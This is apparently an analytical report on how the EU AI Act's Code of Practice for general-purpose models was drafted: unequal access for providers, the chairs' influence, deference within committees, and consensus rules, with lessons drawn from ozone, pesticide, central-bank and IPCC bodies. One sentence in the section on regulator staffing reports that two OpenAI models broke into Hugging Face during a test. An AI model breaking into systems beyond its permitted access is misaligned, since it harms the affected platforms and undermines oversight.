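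Disagreement between companies helps a chair judge their claims about what is feasible. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the think tank CSIS, reports that several industry representatives called mandatory outside assessment unfeasible and too burdensome. Yet Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed with the groups that wanted to make it mandatory. If one leading developer thinks outside assessment can work, at least some of the others probably called it unfeasible because it would be expensive or unwelcome, although the same rule may cost some providers much more than others.

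### Who could talk to the European chairs

The AI Office held the first workshop for providers on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The chairs led the discussion and asked questions based partly on what providers had already submitted. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced that the meeting would follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The AI Office had promised to share minutes with everyone else, but these would only be "high-level".

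This gave providers an early start. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) names the public consultation and the provider workshop as the basis of the first draft, which the working groups began to discuss only the following week. According to the timeline in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers were due to hold their fourth round of workshops with the chairs by late March 2025.

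Everyone else had much less direct contact. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes working groups of about 300 people, whose members could answer polls, fill in a questionnaire, send written questions or ask to speak. Only ten preselected people spoke at each meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl reported that participants submitted questions through the online tool Slido and voted for those they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten, but sources told the campaigners that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat.

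Voting is a reasonable way to find out what 300 people care about, but it works poorly for finding an expert who knows an inconvenient technical fact. If one engineer knew that a proposed test was easy to cheat, nine lawyers with a question about copyright could outvote her.

In December 2024 the European Commission again promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops. According to the campaigners' sources, it had not done so by the end of April. Without the minutes, a researcher who knew a cheaper way to run a test had no way of knowing that a provider had made a claim about its cost, so she couldn't answer it.

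The campaigners also reported a single workshop for civil society, held after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said participants were told only minor changes were still possible. But MediaLaws states that civil society groups and academics never had a workshop. Either way, they had no comparable chance to influence the drafts while the main choices were still open.

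The campaigners wanted a stricter code and relied partly on anonymous sources, but the Commission's own announcements confirm that providers had separate workshops. There was a good reason for these workshops, since the chairs needed detailed answers from people who had trained large models and could hardly get them in a meeting of 300. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. The missing minutes were a bigger problem than the workshops, because without minutes nobody else could check what the providers had said.

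Google, by contrast, thought the process was unfair to model developers, complaining in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that they were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". CSIS's estimate that industry made up roughly 20% of participants supports this, and Caroli warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy. But participants had no vote on the text, so the number of critics mattered less than who got time with the drafters. A stronger argument for Google's position is that the chairs had to find useful technical comments among hundreds of submissions, many presumably from people who had never worked on a large model.

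Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring", telling Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". Whether the workshops amounted to favouritism is a matter of judgement, but the claim about identical channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own invitations, which were for providers only.

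### Who saw the final text first

The gap in access seems to have widened after the third draft of March 2025. Experts from the working groups said that transparency was not a problem at the start, but that the Commission became distinctly less transparent in the last months (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). No further public draft appeared before the final text of 10 July.

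In *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 24 June that companies had received a revised version of the code with simplified measures on systemic risk. A few days later, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that leading US companies had also had bilateral meetings. The Commission then planned a workshop for early July to present the code and the "benefits of signing", according to an internal document seen by Euronews (2025).

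After publication, five members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act or its oversight protested. They asked how the Commission could claim due process when it had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text" (quoted in Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). "Reportedly" suggests that they had not confirmed the claim, but it fits Bertuzzi's account.

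Showing a late draft to the companies that must follow it is sensible because they can spot a deadline nobody could meet or a definition that covers the wrong models. But they can also call a sound measure unworkable, and in June 2025 almost nobody outside the Commission and the drafting team could have replied. Without seeing the providers' comments, outsiders can't tell how many of the late changes were corrections and how many were concessions.

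Several critics of the process later accepted the result. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, two of the five who had protested, said that the code struck a balance despite heavy lobbying, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, preferred the final text to earlier drafts, but its *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* still objected to a "closed-doors process conducted with industry". Torchio and Goodger thought the Commission had mostly managed the drafting skilfully. The unequal access made the code's technical choices much harder to trust, though it did not ruin the code.

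### The ozone panel that industry engineers helped to run

Regulators can get sound advice without excluding industry. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then commonly used in refrigerators, in foams and to clean electronics. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises governments on substitutes. Many of the experts on the panel and its committees have worked for companies that made or used the chemicals.

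The first technology assessment, in 1989, was more optimistic about change than one might expect from such people. It concluded that CFC use could feasibly be cut by more than 95% by 2000, while the treaty required only a 50% cut. Halons, gases used to put out fires, looked even harder to replace. But the experts found that most releases came from tests, training and leaks rather than fires, and that users could recycle existing stocks for the few essential uses. Developed countries stopped nearly all halon production at the start of 1994.

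In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives the technology assessments much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's success. Companies had a reason to send good engineers because they learned how other companies were solving the same problems. An engineer who exaggerated a difficulty might be contradicted by a competitor who had already overcome it. Electronics firms that used CFCs for cleaning had no particular loyalty to CFC producers, so the producers could not speak for all of industry.

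The profit motive also helped, because DuPont and other large producers were developing substitutes that would sell poorly as long as CFCs were cheap and legal. The panel and its committees had co-chairs from different countries and backgrounds, which made it harder for one employer or government to steer them. Stephen Andersen, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, co-chaired the panel for more than two decades.

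The panel had more trouble when these conditions were weaker. Many farmers who used methyl bromide to fumigate soil had nothing to gain from replacing it, and the experts on that chemical were more divided. US strawberry growers were still receiving exemptions about a decade after the 2005 deadline for developed countries. The profit motive also biased chemical companies, which promoted hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and governments had to agree on limits for them in 2016.

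### The glyphosate meeting

The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, an expert group run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization (WHO), had a worse experience with industry. In March 2015 the WHO's cancer agency, IARC, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The Joint Meeting reviewed glyphosate in May 2016 and concluded that its residues in food were unlikely to cause cancer.

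Within days the Guardian reported that the chair, Alan Boobis, was vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which receives much of its funding from industry. The co-chair, Angelo Moretto, was on the board of an affiliated institute. The newspaper also reported that in 2012 ILSI had taken $500,000 from Monsanto, which brought glyphosate to market. Boobis has said his ILSI positions were unpaid.

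The two bodies were answering somewhat different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the Joint Meeting asks whether it is likely to do so in the amounts that people eat. The Joint Meeting also relies on unpublished studies that manufacturers submit, but IARC considers only publicly available ones.

This second difference can matter a great deal. Charles Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, compared IARC's evidence on whether glyphosate damages genes with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency. He found that 99% of the unpublished company studies that the agency relied on found no damage, while 70% of the published studies that IARC relied on found some. Benbrook had been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto. Part of the gap also has innocent explanations, because the company studies mostly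 tested pure glyphosate, whereas many published ones tested the weedkillers on sale, and journals may prefer positive results.

The Joint Meeting would probably have reached the same conclusion under different chairs. The European Food Safety Authority reached a similar one in November 2015 under other leadership, using many of the same company studies. But the chairs' links to ILSI made it much harder for critics to believe that the Joint Meeting had read those studies sceptically.

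### Which of the two the European code resembles

| | Ozone panel | Glyphosate meeting | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the key facts | Makers and users of the chemicals | Manufacturers, alongside published research | Providers, alongside some outside testing |
| Who in industry gained from strict advice | Makers of substitutes | Hardly anyone | Perhaps providers that already test thoroughly |
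| Who could contradict a company | Competitors and industrial users | Academic researchers | Competitors and a few outside testers |
| Chairs' industry links | Some co-chairs worked in industry | Both held posts at industry-funded institutes | No current job at a provider in official biographies |

Like the ozone panel, the European code involved several rival companies whose engineers understood each other's problems. But a looser code benefits all of them, just as a mild finding on glyphosate would help every company that sold it. Pesticide companies must follow detailed international guidelines when they test a chemical. AI companies have far more freedom in how they test a model, so their unpublished results probably deserve more suspicion.

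The chairs could have brought the process closer to the ozone model by holding some workshops with both providers and the firms that build products on their AI models. These product firms suffer if a model fails, and they have less reason than the provider to defend its testing. Insurers and testing companies could take part too, as long as everyone knew that the testing companies stood to gain from strict rules.

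The EU has since tried paired leadership in the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society. In November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This should help balance interests, but neither co-chair automatically gains access to a provider's test results.

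### What would make chairs better informed

Publishing the minutes would be the easiest improvement. "High-level" minutes are of little use if they record only that some providers had concerns about feasibility. They should give each technical claim, the evidence for it and, unless security is at stake, the name of the company that made it. Providers might speak less freely as a result, which is a real drawback, but a chair should be slow to rely on a claim that a company will make only in private.

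Every participant should also receive each draft on the same day. The Commission could still meet providers separately, but other participants could answer the providers' objections before the chairs settled the text. Large companies would keep some advantage because they have more staff to read the drafts. Torchio and Goodger want the Commission to write general guidelines for drafting codes of practice, since EU law has no detailed procedure for drafting them.

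Neither measure would reveal a test result that a company hasn't disclosed. Pesticide regulation partly solves this problem. Since 2021, companies seeking EU approval have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority of the studies they commission, so they can't quietly drop one with bad results. If providers had to register their main safety tests before running them, a chair would know what to ask for and could treat a missing result as a warning.

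Government evaluators could provide a second source of technical information. Two of the European vice-chairs had helped to build the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff Torchio and Goodger put at 250. The AI Office also invited foreign public agencies to observe the drafting process. But observers may be unable to share relevant test results if companies gave access on condition of secrecy.

The AI Office now has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, according to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These powers came too late for the chairs of 2025, but they could help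 whoever revises the code if the Commission finds a lawful way to share confidential answers with outside experts.

Regulators also need staff who know how to use their legal powers. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that in July 2025 the AI Office was still looking for a lead scientist and had spent almost a year trying to find a manager for its safety unit. A year later, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

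The chairs need paid technical staff, who should meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the chairs. Even two or three engineers could rerun a provider's test on a released model, work out what a clause would cost and tell the chairs which results were missing. The Commission paid consultants to organise the 2025 process, and it could also pay a few people to check the companies' claims.

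## How much a chair can move a committee's verdict

Good information helps little unless the chair can get it into the text. The chair's ability to do that depends on the powers of the job and on how readily other members defer. Researchers have studied this in medical panels, drug committees and especially the committee that sets US interest rates. Most find that a chair has far more influence than one vote would suggest, though they disagree about how much.

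### The chair's tools

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that governments guard their authority closely but let someone chair their negotiations because talks tend to fail otherwise. When there are many parties and issues, the parties cannot agree on what to discuss. They also hide what they would accept, because admitting it weakens their position, so they can miss a deal that all of them would have preferred to no deal. Governments let the chair manage the agenda, broker compromises and speak for the group to outsiders.

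The same powers allow a chair to favour some outcomes over others. Suppose three members must decide which danger AI companies should test for first, and they rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Manipulation |
| Member 2 | Manipulation | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
| Member 3 | Biological weapons | Manipulation | Cyberattacks |

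If the three members vote on two options at a time, cyberattacks beat biological weapons, biological weapons beat manipulation, and manipulation beats cyberattacks, each by two votes to one. A chair who wants cyberattacks to win can first hold the vote between the other two. Biological weapons win that vote and then lose to cyberattacks. The chair could make either of the other options win by starting with a different pair, as long as everyone votes honestly.

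A chair can influence the verdict more subtly by framing the question. If the chair asks whether companies should allow outside testing, the committee will argue about the principle, but if the chair asks when a company may skip it, the committee has already accepted the principle and will argue about exceptions. The chair also decides who speaks first, while the other members are still making up their minds. At the end of the meeting, the chair sums up what the committee agreed, and anyone who remembers it differently has to reopen the discussion when people want to leave.

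As a broker, the chair meets the parties separately and learns about limits they won't reveal to each other. This helps the chair find a text that everyone can accept. If there are several such texts, Tallberg expects the chair to choose the one closest to the chair's own preferences.

Drafting the text is probably a chair's strongest tool. Chairs often replace competing proposals with a single negotiating text. The parties then comment on the chair's wording instead of defending their own, and any wording that nobody objects to stays in.

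Tallberg assumes that chairs use these tools for their own ends when they can, but also describes a rival view, in which chairs mostly try to be impartial, as others expect them to be. On that view, their influence comes from trust, which they will lose if they visibly take sides. Either view could fit a given chair, and neither gives the size of the effect.

### Who talks and what the group discusses

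Pagliari and Grimshaw (2002), in *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development*, recorded a group of 19 core members writing a guideline for family doctors. The group met four times in a year, for three hours each time. The researchers measured each member's share of the words spoken in the meetings that member attended.

The chair spoke by far the most. Hospital consultants and specialists also spoke a lot, while the nurse and the pharmacist said least. The chair was a family doctor, and the other three family doctors were fairly quiet, so the chair's large share probably came from the role more than from professional status. Only four core members, including the chair, attended every meeting. In a group like that, the chair may be one of the few people who remember why an earlier question was settled the way it was.

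However, a chair who talks a lot may be drawing out quieter people rather than swaying the decision, and Pagliari and Grimshaw thought this one was attentive to individual members. They did not analyse the guideline's content, so they could not tell whether the chair had changed any recommendation.

James Larson, Pennie Foster-Fishman and Timothy Franz ran an experiment on leadership style in *Leadership Style and the Discussion of Shared and Unshared Information in Decision-Making Groups* (1998). They gave some facts to every member of a group and others to only one member. Groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows, even when only one member holds the decisive fact. Groups with participative leaders, who encouraged everyone to contribute, brought up more facts of both kinds. But directive leaders were more likely to repeat facts once someone had mentioned them, particularly facts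 that only one member had been given.

A good chair of an AI code would need to get the one engineer who knows of a flaw in a proposed test to describe it, and then keep the committee discussing the flaw when others return to familiar arguments.

### What interest-rate decisions reveal

The Federal Open Market Committee sets short-term interest rates in the United States. Researchers can compare the rate each member wanted with the rate the committee chose, because the committee kept detailed records of its discussions and its decisions are numbers.

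In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) estimated how much members' preferences affected decisions at 268 meetings of the US central bank's rate-setting committee between 1966 and 1990. For each percentage point by which the chair wanted to change the interest rate, the committee changed it by more than 0.8 points. The effect for governors, the members who sit on the bank's board in Washington, was about half as large. The effect of a voting member's preference rose by about 0.05 points for each favourable reference other members made to them, net of unfavourable ones.

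These figures partly reflect agreement, because everyone on the committee was looking at the same economy. Even a member with no influence would often have wanted what the committee ended up doing. Regional reserve bank presidents who had no vote that year did almost as well on this measure as those who had one. The gap between the chair and everyone else is therefore more informative than the 0.8.

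Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea's *Committee Decisions on Monetary Policy* (2005) estimated the preferences of Federal Open Market Committee members under Arthur Burns, who chaired the committee from 1970 to 1978. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (2020) reports that the book put Burns's weight in the committee's decisions at roughly 40% to 50%. If all twelve votes had carried equal weight, each member would have had about 8%.

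Burns seems to have gained some of this weight by speaking early. In *The persuasive power of a Committee Chairman* (2007), Chappell and colleagues found that members asked for rates closer to his when he made a recommendation near the start of the meeting. He may have chosen to speak first when agreement already looked likely, which would produce the same pattern. But members' responses were also related to their personal and political loyalties, so members were probably not reacting to the arguments alone.

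Riboni and Ruge-Murcia doubt that chairs are this powerful. The committee always adopts the chair's proposal, but they argue that this is because chairs propose only what will pass. In their model, the chair proposes a rate and the committee votes. If the committee rejects it, the median member, whose preferred rate lies in the middle, gets to make a counter-proposal with probability γ. When γ is 0, members must accept the chair's proposal or keep the existing rate. As γ rises, the chair has to propose something closer to what the median member wants.

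They fitted the model to decisions from October 1974 to December 2008, under five chairs. For every chair, a moderately inclusive version fitted better than one in which the chair dictated the rate. They also distrust the preferences that members state in meetings. A chair who asks for a quarter of a point may privately want half a point but know that the others won't accept it. Gary Richardson, the Federal Reserve's first official historian, similarly suggested to KSMU (2026) that chairs gauge the other members' views in the weeks before a vote and adjust their position.

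If Riboni and Ruge-Murcia are right, both the 0.8 and Burns's 40% to 50% are too high, because they include some of the chair's concessions as victories. But Riboni and Ruge-Murcia agree that chairs can get policies closer to their own preferences than other members can.

Howes and colleagues found that members who voted against the decision had less influence at later meetings. Even members who strongly disagreed seldom voted against it, and the best predictor of dissent was who held the chair. A lopsided vote under a strong chair is therefore weak evidence that the members agree.

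### Voting in order and voting at once

Members of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees used to vote one after another, so most knew how some colleagues had voted before casting their own votes. The agency worried that members were following each other and, in 2007, told committees to vote simultaneously. Newham and Midjord (2018), in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, collected more than ten thousand votes from before and after the change. In a later version of the study, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), they estimated that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that about 9% of the votes cast in sequence were actually cast this way.

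On a panel of twelve, that is about one vote per question, which would rarely change a lopsided result but could easily change a close one. Following others can be sensible, because a colleague's vote contains information. But the committee then counts the first voter's opinion several times and loses the opinions of those who followed.

Simultaneous voting removes only part of this problem, because members have usually heard each other speak before they vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the agency's panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. This doesn't rule out herding, in which late speakers follow early ones into the majority, because the study excluded unanimous votes. A plausible explanation for the votes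 it did include is that early speakers shaped the majority and late speakers had less chance to persuade anyone. A chair who picks the first speaker may therefore affect the result without commenting on the product.

### Why members defer

In Granic and Wagner's *Where Power Resides in Committees* (2018), committees of three chose among three options in a laboratory, with money at stake. Their preferences formed the same kind of circle as in the example about testing. The chair's only extra power was to break ties.

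In theory, this power should have hurt the chair. If all three vote for their favourite, there is a tie and the chair's favourite wins. The other two can foresee this, and both prefer the chair's last choice to the chair's first. They should therefore both vote for the chair's last choice and win two to one.

In practice, chairs got their way much more often than that. Usually another member sided with the chair, even though that member could have earned more by voting differently. Members did this more often when the chair held the position legitimately than when the experimenters assigned it at random. Labeling the position made no difference.

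Granic and Wagner mention experiments by Blinder and Morgan in which groups performed about as well without a leader as with one, but the members of those groups all wanted the same thing. Drafting an AI code is closer to Granic and Wagner's setting because the participants' interests conflict. If people defer more to a chair who seems to deserve the position, a weak clause backed by a Turing Award winner may meet less resistance than it should.

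### When a strong chair helps

Suppose five committee members must decide whether a proposed safety test works, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge separately and vote, there is about an 84% chance that at least three of them, a majority, are right. If the other four follow the chair, the committee is right only as often as the chair is, 70% of the time.

Partial deference lowers accuracy nearly as much as full deference. If each of the four other members follows the chair half the time and otherwise judges alone, the committee is right about 73% of the time. Following the chair would be more accurate than voting separately only if the chair were right more than about 89% of the time.

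Lobbying changes the picture. Suppose lobbyists push the wrong answer, and anyone they win over always votes for it:

| | Chance of a correct decision if members judge separately | If members follow the chair |
|---|---|---|
| No lobbying | 84% | 70% |
| Lobbyists win over two ordinary members | 34% | 70% |
| Lobbyists win over the chair | 65% | 0% |

A strong chair therefore protects the text as long as lobbyists cannot win over the chair. When members defer to the chair, lobbyists have only one person to persuade, so conflict-of-interest rules for chairs matter more. A strong chair's honest mistakes will also end up in the text, and those rules cannot prevent them.

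The 84% figure is optimistic for AI because it assumes that members make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same misleading result from a company, they will probably all be wrong, and no voting rule will correct the error.

### Procedures that limit the chair's mistakes

Committees have little official guidance on a chair's influence over their verdicts. The National Academies' *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) sets US standards on chairs with conflicts of interest, but none for how guideline groups should deliberate, because its authors couldn't think of one that would suit every group.

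The easiest remedy is to have members write down their judgements before the discussion starts. Pagliari and Grimshaw similarly suggested that members rate each recommendation independently before the guideline is published. Those ratings can reveal disagreement that never surfaced in meetings, but by then members have spent months listening to the chair. Earlier ratings would keep more of the independence that the 84% figure depends on.

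Written judgements can also help a chair resist lobbying. The chair still controls the wording, but if drafters have recorded that a test should be mandatory and the clause becomes optional after a meeting with companies, people will notice the change and somebody will have to explain what they learned at the meeting.

Chairs can also hold back their own opinion until others have given theirs. Burns's example suggests that this matters, although it takes some discipline. A chair who has read everything may be the best-informed person in the room, and the group needs that knowledge, so the chair could start by presenting the evidence and wait to give a verdict until the others have given theirs.

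Co-chairs can watch each other, and Tallberg lists them among the ways governments keep an elected chair under control. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council mentions in *Guideline development group* that some groups have one co-chair for the subject and another for the methods. In an AI code, the subject co-chair would know how companies test models, and the methods co-chair would check that each measure has evidence behind it. The arrangement fails if the two think alike or one always gives way.

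Published reasons let outsiders find errors the drafters missed. For each disputed clause, the chair could state which alternatives the drafters considered, what evidence they based their decision on and whether any drafter disagreed. Publishing everything the drafters say to each other would probably go too far, because they need some room to change their minds and publication could discourage dissent. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia cite research by Meade and Stasavage, who found that members of the interest-rate committee became less inclined to dissent from the chair after 1993, when they learned that transcripts would be published after five years.

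### The chairs of the European code

Inside the drafting process, the European chairs had more control than the head of the Federal Reserve. They wrote the drafts, and no participant could propose a rival text that they had to accept or defeat. In Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's terms, γ was close to zero for the working groups. The main limits on the chairs came from outside the process, since companies could refuse to sign the code and the Commission could find it inadequate.

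The AI Office had planned to name a coordinating chair but did not list one. A coordinator could have spread one person's mistake through the whole code, whereas with thirteen drafters and no coordinator, a mistake was more likely to stay within a chapter. But a coordinator could also have refused a late concession on everyone's behalf, or spotted a gap between two groups' drafts. The AI Office worked with the chairs on consistency, so some of the influence a coordinator would have had presumably passed to the Office, which had appointed the chairs.

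Sharing the drafting should have made the safety chapter more accurate. If nine people are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. The real gain was surely smaller, because several of the nine had similar backgrounds in AI governance and all of them relied on providers for some facts.

It also depends on how they divided the work. People who write a long text together on a short deadline often split it up and read each other's parts quickly. A clause with nine names on it may have been written by one person whom the other eight trusted. By the arithmetic above, such a clause would be right 70% of the time, although readers would reasonably expect more from nine experts.

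Whoever revises the code could avoid this without slowing the work much. The drafters could pick the ten or so clauses that companies and critics dispute most, such as the exemption for providers that fail to find an outside evaluator, rather than vote on every sentence. Each drafter would write a short judgement on those clauses before seeing the others' views and before the next workshop with providers. Even the five weeks between drafts would have left time for that.

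## What the search for consensus does to strength and accuracy

When drafters disagree about a clause, they need a rule for settling the dispute, and that rule can shape the text as much as their opinions do. Unanimity requires every party to agree. Consensus usually requires only that nobody keeps objecting, even if some parties are unhappy. A majority vote requires more than half to agree. In a chair's synthesis, the chair consults everyone and then decides what to write.

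Suppose seven parties are negotiating how strict a testing clause should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The strictest levels they will accept are 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, and the group adopts the strictest level its decision rule allows.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | 3 |
| Consensus | 3 if the most reluctant party holds out, 5 if it gives way |
| Majority vote | 6, which four of the seven accept |
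| Chair's synthesis | Whatever the chair decides; 5.7 if the chair averages the positions |

Unanimity rewards bluffing. If the party at 3 claims that it can't go above 1, the result falls to 1. The same bluff lowers the average only slightly, from 5.7 to 5.4, and has no effect on a majority vote, because four parties still accept 6.

Under a unanimity rule, adding parties can weaken the result but never strengthen it. Nearly 1,000 people attended the European code's opening meeting, and requiring them all to agree would probably have left the chairs with almost nothing to write.

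A stricter clause isn't always better, though. If evaluators are competent to run tests only up to level 4, companies can't follow the stricter clause that a majority vote produces, but they can follow the slightly weak one that unanimity produces.

### Whether consensus made climate reports too cautious

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a UN body through which governments commission scientists to assess climate research. It has sought consensus since 1988, long enough for researchers to compare its forecasts with what happened.

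In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperatures stayed within the projected range, though towards the top. The IPCC's first report, from 1990, had instead predicted too much warming.

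Their most instructive case is the West Antarctic ice sheet. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than computer models had simulated. The IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at roughly the same rate, and projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, with a caveat about what the figure left out. It could instead have published several rough estimates, or presented its figure as a probable minimum. Within a few years, individual scientists had published estimates of up to two metres.

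A group that can't agree on how to estimate a danger may leave it out of the total, and hurried readers will then treat it as zero. Drafters of an AI code could make the same mistake with a risk that has no accepted test.

However, there is little evidence that consensus itself caused the understatement. Brysse and colleagues mainly blame scientists' habits, such as demanding more evidence for dramatic claims than for dull ones, and their fear of seeming alarmist. In 1992 newspapers attacked NASA scientists for warning of an Arctic ozone hole that did not appear that spring. Scientists working alone would feel these pressures too. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger in groups but did not measure this. The climate scientists at the blog RealClimate (2019) were unconvinced even by the basic thesis, and thought the examples showed a preference for numbers over qualitative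 reasoning.

More recent evidence seems to point the other way. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims. They found that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers lean towards the more severe end of the ranges in its technical summaries, and that newspapers lean further still. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke argues that this directly contradicts Brysse and colleagues. He puts the shift in the summaries at 4% to 13% of the maximum possible, with the peak in 2007.

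But Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with the technical text behind them, while Brysse and colleagues compared forecasts with what later happened. The 2007 summary could have emphasised 59 centimetres of sea-level rise rather than 18 and still understated the danger, because the whole range left out faster ice loss.

### What governments take out of climate summaries

After IPCC scientists finish a long report, governments approve its short summary line by line. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* (2022) describes the process. Delegates usually meet for a week, with the scientists on a podium to answer them. If a few delegations object to a sentence, the session chair sends them into a corner or the corridor with the scientists to find new wording. Larger disputes go to a formal side meeting. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If objections persist, governments can record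 them in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

A text can grow longer during the search for consensus. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) found in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* that all eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments grew by 17% to 53% between the draft sent to governments and the final version. They also sorted all 886 revisions to one summary by purpose. The scientists had made 598 of these before the approval meeting, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. Changes made during the meeting more often concerned policy relevance and emphasis.

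One of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote this summary, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* He was hardly a neutral judge of the reasons for its revision, but his involvement doesn't affect the word counts.

The summaries shrank where the politics were most sensitive. In the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, the section on international cooperation went from 677 words to 233. The summary also lost three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, a journalist's account, reports that in 2023 Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear.

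Governments seem to have been more willing to accept alarming findings than findings about who was responsible or how well countries were cooperating. That is a bad sign for any AI code that companies approve line by line, because a code mostly states who must do what. Companies might well agree to a forceful description of the risks but accept very few duties.

### What consensus is good for

A demanding rule also keeps out weak claims. Take the five committee members from the earlier example, each of whom is right 70% of the time and judges independently. Suppose they consider 100 proposed safety measures, of which half are sound:

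| Rule for including a measure | Sound measures included, out of 50 | Unsound measures included, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | About 8 | Almost none |
| At least three must agree | About 42 | About 8 |

Nearly everything in the unanimous text is sound, but it leaves out about 42 good measures. Those omissions may be acceptable in a scientific report, since opponents can use one false claim to discredit the rest. They are much more serious in a safety code, where a missing measure can leave a danger unaddressed. Real committees do better than this example because they can fix a weak proposal instead of voting it down.

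The need to satisfy opponents can also make scientists prepare better. *Changing climate change* describes how a 2013 summary came to include the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, which were reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved. The scientists had heard that objections were coming and had made sure the underlying chapter's text was well supported. By Mach and colleagues' count, the findings on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275 during the government review.

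Agreement also makes a text harder to dismiss. De Pryck considers government approval one of the main reasons policymakers accept the IPCC's reports as legitimate. Campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court. For the same reason, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended that the UN involve governments deeply in its scientific reports on AI. But approval binds governments only loosely. In 2018 the United States approved a summary on 1.5°C of warming, then asked for the meeting's report to state that approval did not mean endorsing every finding.

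Hulme points out in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022) that if a text has authority because everyone agrees with it, a critic needs only one credible dissenter to undermine it. Courts avoid this problem because people accept a majority ruling if they accept the procedure that led to it.

Hulme also cites conditions under which agreement is good evidence that a claim is true. The experts should share standards of evidence and come from different backgrounds, and separate lines of evidence should support the same conclusion. AI safety currently meets these conditions poorly. Experts still argue about what a model test can prove, and several who wrote the European safety chapter had similar careers.

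### Formal consensus methods in medicine

Medical organisations often define consensus more exactly. In the Delphi method, experts rate statements privately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. In the nominal group technique, they rate privately, discuss the results in person and rate again. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (1998) lists these two and the consensus conference as the main approaches in health care. The organisers can decide in advance what share of the experts must agree, so that a single objector has no veto.

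*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared participants within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Doctors who performed a procedure were more likely to rate it as appropriate than doctors who did not. People whose work would be measured by a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Hutchings and Raine therefore preferred groups that mix specialties, although they found little general evidence about how members' other characteristics affect the result.

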